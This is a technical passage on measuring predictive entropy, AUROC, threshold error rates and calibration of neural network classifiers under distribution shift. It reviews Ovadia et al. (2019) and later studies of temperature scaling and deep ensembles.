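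In the first set, every OOD input has higher entropy than every ID input. In the second set, two OOD inputs have higher entropy than all the ID inputs and three have lower entropy than all of them, so the OOD input has the higher entropy in only 10 of the 25 pairs. This gives an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing, even though mean entropy is half a nat higher on the OOD inputs. With only five OOD inputs, detecting 95% of them means detecting all five, and in the second set a threshold low enough to do that would also flag every ID input.

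AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect the size of the rise. If the OOD entropies were 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55, the AUROC would still be 1.00, but the rise would be only 0.23 nats and the threshold would have to fall between 0.50 and 0.51. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) illustrate this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* with several simulated models that have the same AUROC. Some leave a wide range of workable thresholds and others almost none.

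Another measure is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, so entropy must be divided by ln K. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, one curve plots the share of ID inputs with scores above it, and a second plots the share of OOD inputs with scores below it. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves, and lower is better.

The first area equals the mean scaled entropy on ID data, and the second equals 1 minus the mean scaled entropy on OOD data. Hence

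AUTC = ½ × (1 − entropy rise / ln K).

For entropy scaled in this way, AUTC is therefore the entropy rise in another form, so it also fails to distinguish the two OOD sets in the five-input example, which both have an AUTC of 0.39. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting AUTC with error rates at a fixed threshold, which would distinguish the two sets.

The two kinds of measure can also disagree on real data. In the results for pytorch-ood's script, entropy had a better AUROC than confidence on the same CIFAR-100 network (81.2% against 78.8%) but a slightly worse AUTC (38.4% against 37.3%). Entropy ranked more pairs of inputs correctly, but its scaled means were slightly closer together. Entropy came seventh of the 14 detectors by AUROC, behind methods that use the logits directly, so a mediocre AUROC can be due to the choice of entropy as the score as well as to the network.

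### Thresholds and error rates

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers define the false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95, in two incompatible ways. Some treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs and the rate is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. Others treat ID inputs as positive, so the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs and the rate is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. Margaryan and Hamelryck use this second definition. The two rates can differ greatly for the same model, and some papers do not specify which one they report.

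Under the first convention, the threshold also changes with each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a confidence-based detector, on a CIFAR-10 network with a single threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The detector missed 4% of the images from a reduced version of ImageNet, 11% of a set of scene photographs and 51% of SVHN. Few readers would expect it to miss half the SVHN images from its AUROC on that dataset, which was 89.9%.

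One recommendation is to choose the threshold on in-distribution data or on a separate out-of-distribution validation set, then use it for every out-of-distribution test set. With CIFAR-100 as the validation set, ODIN missed only 17% of SVHN images, but it rejected 20% of the in-distribution CIFAR-10 images.

None of these summaries depends on how common OOD inputs are in use, but the share of flagged inputs that are OOD does. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 20% of ID inputs. If a fifth of all inputs are OOD, as in the mixture that Aldomà and colleagues used, about 54% of the flagged inputs are OOD. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, about 5% are.

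### Intervals

A bootstrap interval indicates how much a summary might change with a different sample of test inputs. One draws a random sample of the ID entropies, with replacement and of the original size, does the same for the OOD entropies, and recomputes the summary. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two models, one should use the same inputs for both in each repetition. With CIFAR-10-C, one should resample the original images and keep all corrupted copies of each image together, since they are not independent.

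Bootstrapping the test inputs captures only the variation due to the choice of inputs. Retraining the same network from a different random start can change its mean entropy much more. Zamyatin and colleagues trained each method five times, and the 95% interval for a single network's mean entropy on SVHN was 0.480 ± 0.096 nats. Ten-class entropies lie between 0 and 2.30 nats, so their standard deviation is at most 1.15, and the 95% sampling error in the mean over SVHN's standard test set of about 26,000 images is at most about ±0.014 nats. A bootstrap on one trained network would therefore have given an interval at least six times too narrow for a claim about the method.

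### How the ratio compares with AUROC in practice

*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) contains one of the fuller comparisons. Several members of an ordinary deep ensemble can learn nearly the same function, so they added a term to the training updates that pushes members apart, either in their weights or in their outputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin compared six versions of this method with an ordinary ensemble and three earlier methods, using five random seeds.

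The first task was to train on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and test on MNIST digits as OOD data, with 50 members in each ensemble. The second was to train on CIFAR-10 and test on SVHN, with 20 members. For each method they report the entropy ratio, AUROC and accuracy, as well as the AUROC of a disagreement score. This score is based on the squared distance between each member's probabilities and the average, so it differs from the mutual information defined earlier. The table shows a selection of the results.

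| Training data → OOD data | Method | Accuracy | Entropy ratio | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | Deep ensemble | 91.1% | 6.26 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| | kde-WGD | 91.2% | 6.59 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| | ssge-WGD | 91.2% | 6.52 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Deep ensemble | 85.6% | 2.24 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| | f-SVGD | 84.5% | 1.97 | 0.783 | 0.712 |
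| | hyper-deep ensemble | 84.7% | 1.95 | 0.789 | 0.743 |

The ratio and AUROC mostly agree. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary deep ensemble is the best of the ten methods by both measures. But the two measures rank some pairs of methods in opposite orders. On FashionMNIST, kde-WGD has a higher ratio than ssge-WGD but a lower AUROC. These two new methods differ in how they estimate the force between ensemble members. On CIFAR-10, the same happens with f-SVGD, an earlier method that pushes the members' outputs apart, and the hyper-deep ensemble, whose members have different training settings. The gaps are small, especially between the CIFAR-10 ratios, but the AUROC differences exceed the reported error of 0.001.

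The ratios alone are not enough to calculate the rise in nats, because the table does not include mean entropies. The limits from the previous section give a rough range. If average confidence equals accuracy, the deep ensemble's ID entropy on FashionMNIST is at least 0.12 nats, and the rise is at least 0.65 nats. The rise could be as large as 1.93 nats, which would bring the OOD entropy to its maximum of ln 10. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.25 to 0.91 nats. The two ranges overlap, so either rise could be the larger one, even though the ratios are as different as 6.26 and 2.24.

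The disagreement score did better than entropy for all ten methods on the first task and worse for all ten on the second. D'Angelo and Fortuin presented the first result as a new insight, but it evidently depends on the data. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that scores based on disagreement did not reliably help on ImageNet-scale problems, where mutual information was similar on ID and OOD data. Aldomà and colleagues also report that mutual information was not systematically higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

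Zamyatin and colleagues used the same two datasets and got a different result. Their ensemble's average disagreement, measured by the closely related Jensen–Shannon divergence, rose from 0.037 on ordinary test images to 0.277 on unfamiliar ones. Their ensemble was also much more accurate than D'Angelo and Fortuin's, at 95.2%. Less accurate members probably disagree more about ordinary test images, so their disagreement would rise less on unfamiliar ones.

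The ranking of the training methods also changed between tasks, so testing on one task would not have been enough to compare them. On FashionMNIST, the three new methods that push the members' outputs apart had the highest entropy ratios, and their AUROCs of 0.969 to 0.971 were better than the ordinary ensemble's 0.958. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were about 0.79, worse than the ordinary ensemble's 0.843.

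### How recent papers report it

Zamyatin and colleagues come close to the full procedure. They tested whether BatchEnsemble, which makes several members by slightly modifying one shared set of weights, behaves like a real ensemble. They report mean entropy on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and on SVHN, along with accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, and they recommend that others report entropy and disagreement alongside the usual metrics. Readers can calculate the rise, ratio and share of headroom on SVHN from the reported means.

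| Method | ID entropy | SVHN entropy | Rise | Ratio | Share of headroom | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.073 | 0.480 | 0.41 | 6.6 | 18% | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.120 | 0.608 | 0.49 | 5.1 | 22% | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.136 | 0.829 | 0.69 | 6.1 | 32% | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.088 | 0.495 | 0.41 | 5.6 | 18% | 0.888 |

The deep ensemble ranks first on every measure except the ratio. The single network ranks first on the ratio because its in-distribution entropy is so low, but its lead is well within the variation between training runs. BatchEnsemble has the same rise in entropy as the single network, which supports the conclusion that it behaves like a single network.

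Zamyatin and colleagues also report accuracy on the corrupted images, so one can check whether the entropies were high enough. The single network was 55.8% accurate. A model whose average confidence matches that accuracy must have a mean entropy of at least 0.61 nats, but the network's was 0.33, so it was clearly overconfident. The deep ensemble's entropy rose more, to 0.593, just above its own lower limit of 0.589. That was still too low, with an expected calibration error of 20.6%.

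Margaryan and Hamelryck rely more on plots. They trained small Bayesian networks on MNIST and used FashionMNIST as OOD data. They state the unit and the formulas, show smoothed histograms for both datasets, and average their results over three seeds. Their tables give AUROC and FPR95 but not mean entropy, so readers must estimate the size of the rise from the plots.

AUROC and FPR95 rank one pair of networks differently. A network with a circulant layer, a compact alternative to ordinary convolution, had a higher AUROC than the convolutional network (0.73 against 0.62) but a worse FPR95, accepting 84% of the clothing images at the chosen threshold compared with 72%. The convolutional network's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds, so three runs are too few to be sure of the difference in FPR95.

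In their galaxy study, Prakash and colleagues report that mean log entropy on unfamiliar galaxies rose from −0.358 with an ordinary softmax classifier to about −0.22 with IsoMaxPlus, which replaces the logits with distances to a learned prototype for each class. They mark the corresponding means for familiar galaxies with lines on the histograms but don't give the values in the text, which makes it harder to compare entropy on familiar and unfamiliar galaxies.

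The missing means matter because IsoMaxPlus increases entropy on familiar and unfamiliar galaxies alike. During training it multiplies the distances by 10 before applying the softmax function, and at prediction time it omits that factor, which is the same as raising the temperature tenfold after training. A higher OOD mean would therefore be likely even if the method separated the two groups no better. The histograms are stronger evidence for the method, since Prakash and colleagues report less overlap between the two groups than with the ordinary classifier.

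### A checklist for published claims

- Does the paper give each model's entropy on held-out ID test data, as well as its accuracy?
- Did the temperature stay the same for ID and OOD data, and did the researchers choose it without using the OOD test sets?
- Are the OOD inputs shifted or new-class, near or far, and does each set have its own result?
- Does the entropy come from the averaged prediction, and does the paper state the unit and the number of classes?
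- Is there a measure of size, such as the entropy rise, and a measure of overlap, such as AUROC or a pair of histograms?
- Which mistakes does the false-positive rate count, and does one threshold apply to every OOD set?
- Do the intervals cover several training runs or only the choice of test inputs?
- For shifted inputs, does the paper report accuracy on those same inputs, so that readers can tell how much the entropy should have risen?

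## What Ovadia et al. (2019) found under dataset shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven methods for obtaining class probabilities from a neural network, using data that resembled the training data and data that did not. They knew of no earlier comparison on this scale. Temperature scaling works well when the test data resemble the validation data, but they wanted to know which methods still give useful probabilities when the data change.

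### Seven methods and six tasks

Ovadia and colleagues compared a single network, the same network after temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and two variants that reduce computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They left out detectors designed specifically to recognise OOD inputs. Some of those detectors train on OOD data, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

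The last-layer variants need much less computation than full dropout or an ensemble, because only the last layer has to run repeatedly.

| Task | Network | Shifted inputs | New-class inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet | Rotated or translated digits | notMNIST letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same corruptions | None |
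| 20 Newsgroups, ten of the 20 groups | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | None | The other ten groups; One Billion Word text |
| Criteo ad clicks | Three hidden layers | Randomised features | None |
| Bacterial genomes, 10 classes | Convolutional network | None | 60 other classes of bacteria |

Each image test set has 80 corrupted versions, covering 16 types of corruption at five strengths. The Criteo task is to use 13 numerical and 26 categorical features to predict whether a user clicks on an advertisement. To simulate shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability, then increased that probability. This roughly imitates a live advertising system, where categories appear and disappear over time.

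On every task except ImageNet, Ovadia et al. (2019) tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each method, choosing the values with the best log-likelihood on held-out validation data. They therefore did not use the unfamiliar test sets for tuning.

Ovadia et al. define shifted inputs as ones whose true label is still among the model's classes, but in the text experiment they also call the ten held-out newsgroups "shifted". Posts from those groups are new-class inputs, because their true labels are not among the model's classes. The held-out groups are a near set, since their posts come from the same collection as the training data, and the One Billion Word text is a far set.

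### Why they reported entropy

Ovadia and colleagues could compute accuracy, Brier score, NLL and ECE on shifted inputs because these inputs still have correct labels. Inputs from new classes have no correct label, so for these inputs they plotted histograms of confidence and predictive entropy. They hoped entropy would increase as accuracy fell on shifted inputs, and would be high on inputs from new classes.

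Ovadia et al. also warned that entropy and ECE are not proper scoring rules, so a trivial prediction can get the best possible value. Their example is a model that always predicts the overall class frequencies, which are uniform if the classes are equally common.

The warning applies to useless predictions in general. Ovadia et al. do not argue that a less accurate model tends to have higher entropy everywhere, and they do not adjust their entropy results for accuracy.

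Ovadia et al. (2019) also plotted accuracy on mixtures of familiar and new-class inputs, counting only predictions above each confidence threshold and marking every prediction on a new-class input as wrong. For example, a model that is 95% accurate on familiar data gets 47.5% of an even mixture right before any threshold is applied. If the model is less confident on the new inputs, accuracy increases as the threshold rises and excludes them.

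### Entropy on letters and house numbers

On MNIST, every method became less accurate as the digits were rotated or moved further. The methods' accuracies were hard to tell apart, but their Brier scores differed more. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but a much better Brier score than the other methods under heavy shift. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, it was the least confident method, and its high-confidence predictions were correct more often than the other methods'.

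On the notMNIST letters, most methods had very low entropy, so they assigned letters to digit classes with high confidence. Variational inference had the highest entropy, but it was also the least accurate method on familiar data. One would expect this pattern if its entropy were high on all inputs.

Low accuracy alone could explain only a small part of that entropy. If a ten-class model is 97% accurate and its average confidence equals its accuracy, its mean entropy on in-distribution data is at most 0.20 nats. The baseline could be much higher only if variational inference were underconfident on ordinary digits. Variational inference's Brier scores on shifted digits are also evidence in its favour, because the Brier score penalises needlessly spread-out predictions.

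For models trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on the SVHN house numbers. As in the comparison by Conde and colleagues, this does not show that it separated the two datasets any better, because the same temperature also raised entropy on CIFAR-10 images.

Ensembles also had high entropy on SVHN. They were the most accurate method on corrupted images, so low accuracy is a less likely explanation for their high entropy, but averaging the members' predictions also raises entropy on familiar images. In later tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, entropy rose more from CIFAR-10 to SVHN for an ensemble than for a single network, which supports the view that the ensembles' high entropy on SVHN was a response to unfamiliar images.

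Readers cannot compare out-of-distribution entropy with in-distribution entropy in the original plots, because neither image panel ("Entropy on OOD" and "CIFAR: Entropy on OOD") includes the ordinary test images. But Ovadia and colleagues released the models' predictions along with their code, so other researchers can add the missing baselines.

### The full comparison on text

For text, the histograms show each method's predictive entropy on in-distribution posts, posts from held-out newsgroups and One Billion Word sentences. Readers can see whether entropy rises on the out-of-distribution text, but the paper doesn't report the mean values needed to calculate by how much.

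For most methods, entropy was highest on the One Billion Word text, lower on the held-out newsgroups and lowest on familiar posts. This order is plausible, since the held-out posts resemble the training data more closely than the One Billion Word text does. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the held-out newsgroups than on familiar posts. According to Ovadia and colleagues, this explains why ensembles had the best accuracy at each confidence threshold when the test data mixed familiar and new text.

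The single network was 95.5% accurate on familiar posts. If its average confidence equalled its accuracy, its mean entropy on those posts was between 0.06 and 0.28 nats, well below the maximum of 2.30. Entropy had plenty of room to rise on the held-out groups, so a high baseline is not a good explanation for the weak results of the other methods.

Dropout and its last-layer variant show most clearly why the ID histograms are useful. The two methods had similar entropies on familiar posts, but last-layer dropout had lower entropy on both kinds of new text. Because the baselines were nearly equal, ordinary dropout's entropy rose more on the new text, which the OOD histograms alone could not have shown.

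Dropout and last-layer variational inference also separated familiar from new text more clearly than the single network did. But last-layer variational inference made more confident errors than the single network on the mixtures, especially when they included One Billion Word text. A method can therefore separate the two entropy histograms more clearly and still give some new inputs very low entropy.

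Temperature scaling ranked first on SVHN but had little effect on the held-out groups. A fitted temperature close to 1 would explain the small effect.

### Calibration on corrupted images

For the corrupted photographs, the appendix gives the quartiles of each score across all the test sets. The upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of the test sets reach or exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
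|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 0.425 | 10.2% | 16.4% | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 0.392 | 7.2% | 12.9% | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 0.299 | 3.2% | 5.3% | 0.667 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 0.349 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 0.754 |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 0.416 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 0.723 |
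| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.431 | 10.6% | 14.8% | 0.766 |

Two details in the appendix can mislead readers. The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but the tabulated values must be sums over classes, because those for ImageNet exceed 0.002, the maximum possible average over its 1,000 classes. The quartile labels for the CIFAR-10 NLL also appear to be reversed, because the single network's NLL is listed as 2.356 at the 25th percentile and 0.578 at the 75th.

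Under shift, temperature scaling reduces the median ECE on CIFAR-10 from 12.7% to 4.9%, but its upper quartile is still 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble. The temperature is set on clean validation images and stays fixed, while the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as the corruption gets more severe. Ovadia et al. conclude that good calibration on in-distribution data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

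Dropout has a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but a much higher upper quartile. The ensemble is therefore better calibrated mainly on the harder test sets. It also has a better Brier score throughout, partly because it is more accurate.

The ImageNet results for dropout illustrate the warning about ECE. Dropout has a lower ECE than the single network at all three quartiles, but a worse Brier score and a worse NLL. Its confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but its probabilities are less useful overall. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. On ImageNet, this is true for ECE, but temperature scaling and last-layer dropout both have better Brier scores and NLLs than dropout.

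Ensembles could have done well only because they have more weights in total. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy shift, so the extra capacity from widening a network does not explain the ensemble's advantage.

Ovadia et al. also varied the size of the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, results kept improving up to 50 networks, but the first five gave most of the gain. Returns also diminished beyond five networks on ImageNet. An ensemble half the size of the one in the main comparison would therefore have kept most of the benefit. Dropout and variational inference gained little from more than about five samples, and the last-layer variants gained little from any extra samples.

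### Ad clicks and bacterial genomes

On the Criteo data, ensembles had the best Brier score for most levels of randomisation, but dropout scored better than ensembles when more than 60% of the categorical values were random. The table gives medians over the levels of shift.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.7% | 0.385 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3% | 0.391 | 0.829 |
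| Deep ensemble | 10.0% | 0.366 | 0.552 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5% | 0.373 | 0.577 |
| Variational inference | 25.4% | 0.512 | 7.479 |

The ensemble has a better Brier score and NLL than the single network but no better ECE, so judging the methods by ECE alone would miss its advantage. Temperature scaling, which was fitted to the validation data, made all three scores worse under shift.

Variational inference failed on the ad-click task. Its scores are the same at every quartile, so they did not change with the amount of shift. A model that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every ad would score almost the same, since about a quarter of the ads received clicks. Such a model would have almost no entropy on any input, whereas variational inference had the highest entropy of any method on notMNIST. A method's high entropy on one task therefore doesn't guarantee high entropy on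 another.

The genome task tests whether a classifier trained on ten classes of bacteria is less confident about DNA sequences from 60 others. Ensembles were clearly best on mixtures of familiar and new sequences, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. Differences in accuracy probably explain little of this ranking, because all the classifiers were about 80% accurate on familiar bacteria. But even for ensembles, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct, because many of the sequences came from bacteria outside the ten classes.

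### Calibration under shift in newer models

Later re-evaluations have mostly measured calibration on shifted inputs rather than entropy on new classes. They test the 2019 study's general conclusions but cannot provide the entropy baselines it lacks.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration still worsened as ImageNet images became more corrupted, but more slowly for two recent architectures, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, but in most families they were better calibrated under strong corruption.

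*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a more striking exception when it compared three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, which implies an average confidence of about 77% if all the calibration error came from underconfidence. As corruption increased, the newer models' ECE fell while the older models' rose. The same contrast appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs.

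This result contradicts the claim that calibration always deteriorates under shift, but it is consistent with the usual cause of deterioration. In both generations, confidence increased relative to accuracy as the images changed. This moves an overconfident model further from calibration, but it initially brings an underconfident model closer.

| Model | ID accuracy | ID confidence | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence |
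|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 90% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| H | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Under shift, both models lose 20 points of accuracy and 10 points of confidence. Model G's confidence matched its accuracy on familiar data, so it becomes 10 points overconfident. Model H started out 10 points underconfident, and its confidence now equals its accuracy. H looks better calibrated under shift only because it was less confident on familiar data. Calibration error on shifted data has the same weakness as OOD entropy, and measuring it on familiar data as well shows that H's advantage comes from its lower starting confidence.

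The improvement also depended on the training data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose with classification error, as it had in older models. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar images rather than from the architectures.

The failure can still be severe on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept the encoders fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the features. Under simulated cloud, mean accuracy over four datasets fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at severity 3 of 5 and 15% at severity 5. Almost every model became overconfident. At the highest severities, using a confidence threshold to reject the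 least confident 10% of images no longer improved accuracy.

Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. Their features changed less when the images were corrupted, and the changes that did occur barely affected their confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training for stable features can leave the classifier with no sign that the input has changed. But the evidence is correlational, and one encoder with very stable features was the least overconfident of all.

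The two large comparisons differ on whether calibration on familiar data predicts calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated architectures on ImageNet also tended to be the best calibrated on its shifted versions. For the satellite encoders, the calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 at the third severity level.

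The choice of models may explain much of this difference. The 180 image models ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to the best systems of 2021, and more accurate models were generally better calibrated under shift. The satellite encoders had very similar calibration to begin with. Mean ECE was 3.4% for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8% for the others. A ranking based on such small differences is unlikely to hold under shift. The 2019 conclusion seems safest for its original purpose of comparing uncertainty methods applied to the same network.

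### Temperature scaling since 2019

The conclusion that temperature scaling is not enough under shift has held up well. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling often improves on the uncorrected network but degrades substantially under severe corruption, especially noise. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE under moderate cloud, from 40.0% to 40.3%.

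Temperature scaling carries a risk with newer models that was less visible in 2019. When a network is overconfident on in-distribution data, scaling uses a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence on all inputs and so helps under shift too, even if the correction is too small. But if the network is underconfident, the temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence even though shift tends to make it overconfident.

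Hekler and colleagues observed this harm with EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 1.8 percentage points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a similar problem in chest X-ray models moved from one hospital dataset to another. The fitted temperatures were all below 1 (0.75 to 0.82). On the new dataset, temperature scaling had no consistent effect on ECE, but it systematically raised confidence on wrong predictions. A temperature below 1 would also explain why temperature scaling did harm on Criteo, though Ovadia and colleagues do not report the value.

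One remedy is to include unfamiliar images when fitting the temperature. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of medical scanner or geographic region. For single models, adding pictures of textures to the validation data improved calibration under shift, even when the task had nothing to do with textures. A set about a tenth the size of the validation set worked well. However, adding these pictures often worsened calibration on familiar data, as one would expect if the correction made the model less confident everywhere.

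### Ensembles since 2019

Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed that ensembles improve calibration under shift. Ensembles of only three models were better calibrated than single models, whether training started from random weights or from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many uses. Ensembles trained from foundation models had the best calibration overall.

Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it to the finished ensemble often gave better calibration on in-distribution data. This is probably because an averaged prediction can never be more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. Averaging calibrated members therefore tends to produce an underconfident ensemble, like model H, and this underconfidence partly offsets the overconfidence that shift causes.

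Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, made a similar point with a signed version of ECE that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. They used real shifts from the WILDS collection, including photographs from new wildlife cameras and reviews by new customers. For convolutional networks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. But when the individual models were already fairly well calibrated, their ensembles tended to be underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues concluded that ensembling makes predictions less confident, which does not always improve calibration.

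For text, they adapted DistilBERT, a pretrained language network, to detect toxic comments and predict the star ratings of reviews. Ensembles lost their advantage on these tasks, as they were no more accurate than their individual members and almost never better calibrated. Variational inference on the last layer had done poorly on the larger tasks in 2019, but here it gave the highest accuracy. It did not improve calibration.

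Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up with nearly the same solution. The ensembles in the satellite study also had limited diversity, because they combined several linear classifiers trained on one fixed encoder. They reduced the ECE at moderate severity, but for one encoder they increased it by 2.7 percentage points under the heaviest cloud. The ensembles of Roschewitz and colleagues drew on several different foundation models, so their members were more likely to disagree.

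However, a shared starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the convolutional networks in the WILDS study also started from shared pretrained weights and their ensembles still did well. Seligmann and colleagues tested only one text architecture and caution that the failure may be specific to it.

Another obstacle is that training or running several large pretrained models can take too much compute, so deep ensembles are often limited to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch (*Asymmetric Duos*, 2025). Ovadia and colleagues tested networks of this kind, and the evidence for ensembles is still strongest for them.

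## How to compare methods that differ in accuracy

Deep ensembles usually did best under shift in the study by Ovadia and colleagues, but they were also the most accurate method on corrupted photographs. A more accurate model tends to have a better Brier score and NLL on any data, and its lower entropy on in-distribution (ID) inputs leaves more room for entropy to rise on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Showing that a method improves uncertainty estimates, and not just accuracy, requires comparing it with an equally accurate alternative or correcting for the difference in accuracy. Either approach can also hide a real advantage.

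### Matching accuracy

The simplest control is to compare only models with the same ID accuracy, for example by training each method at several network sizes and picking the versions whose accuracies match. Overall accuracy then cannot explain any remaining difference in OOD entropy or AUROC.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports results for two methods with nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble of five networks was 92.55% accurate, and MoDEX, a single network that combines several "expert" predictions internally, was 92.46% accurate. At detecting SVHN house numbers, MoDEX scored 91.6 out of 100 and the ensemble scored 84.8. At detecting CIFAR-100 images, they scored 89.3 and 89.2. MoDEX was slightly less accurate than the ensemble, so higher accuracy cannot explain its lead on SVHN.

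When two methods are equally accurate on familiar data, the one with better uncertainty estimates may lose that advantage on shifted data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compares ordinary deep ensembles with cross-validation ensembles, whose members each train on a different part of the data. The two kinds were equally accurate at outlining structures in medical images. The ordinary ensembles were better calibrated and better at identifying failed outlines, but on shifted images the differences were modest and neither kind was consistently better.

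Matching methods on accuracy can remove a benefit that users would get. Averaging five networks raises accuracy and also changes the uncertainty, so a match requires smaller ensemble members or a larger single network. But someone who already has five trained networks still gains by averaging them. Methods with equal accuracy can also differ in confidence, because changing the temperature alters entropy but not the predicted labels.

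### Refitting the temperature

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends comparing log-likelihoods only after fitting a separate temperature for each method. Otherwise the comparison partly reflects calibration errors that temperature scaling would remove. Ensembles need this too, because a temperature of 1 is still not the best choice for them, even though it suits them better than it suits single networks.

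The same applies to entropy. The single ResNet-18 that Zamyatin and colleagues trained had a mean entropy of 0.073 nats on CIFAR-10 but an NLL of 0.237. Fitting a temperature makes these two averages equal on the data used for fitting, so this network needs a temperature above 1. That would raise its in-distribution entropy to between the two values and also raise its entropy on SVHN. The deep ensemble's larger entropy rise may therefore be partly due to the single network's overconfidence.

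Refitting hides the advantage of a method that is well calibrated without validation data. It can also remove the underconfidence that helps some ensembles under shift. Refitting does not equalise accuracy, so the more accurate model will usually still have lower NLL on ID data, and therefore lower entropy.

### Plotting OOD results against ID results

A third option, which doesn't require a matched pair, is to compare each model's accuracy on shifted data with what its ID accuracy predicts. For many kinds of shift, this prediction is close. Taori and colleagues therefore call a model effectively robust only if it does better on shifted data than its ID accuracy predicts.

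*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) describes how to measure this by converting the accuracies of a set of baseline models to probits, fitting a straight line to them, and subtracting the line's prediction from the new model's accuracy on the shifted data. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96.

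Suppose single networks with 90% ID accuracy reach 70% on shifted data, and those with 95% reach 80%. The line through these points predicts 75.6% on shifted data for a network with 93% ID accuracy. If an ensemble of the 90% networks reaches 93% on ID data and 76% on shifted data, it is six points more accurate than its members on shifted data, but its effective robustness is only 0.4 points.

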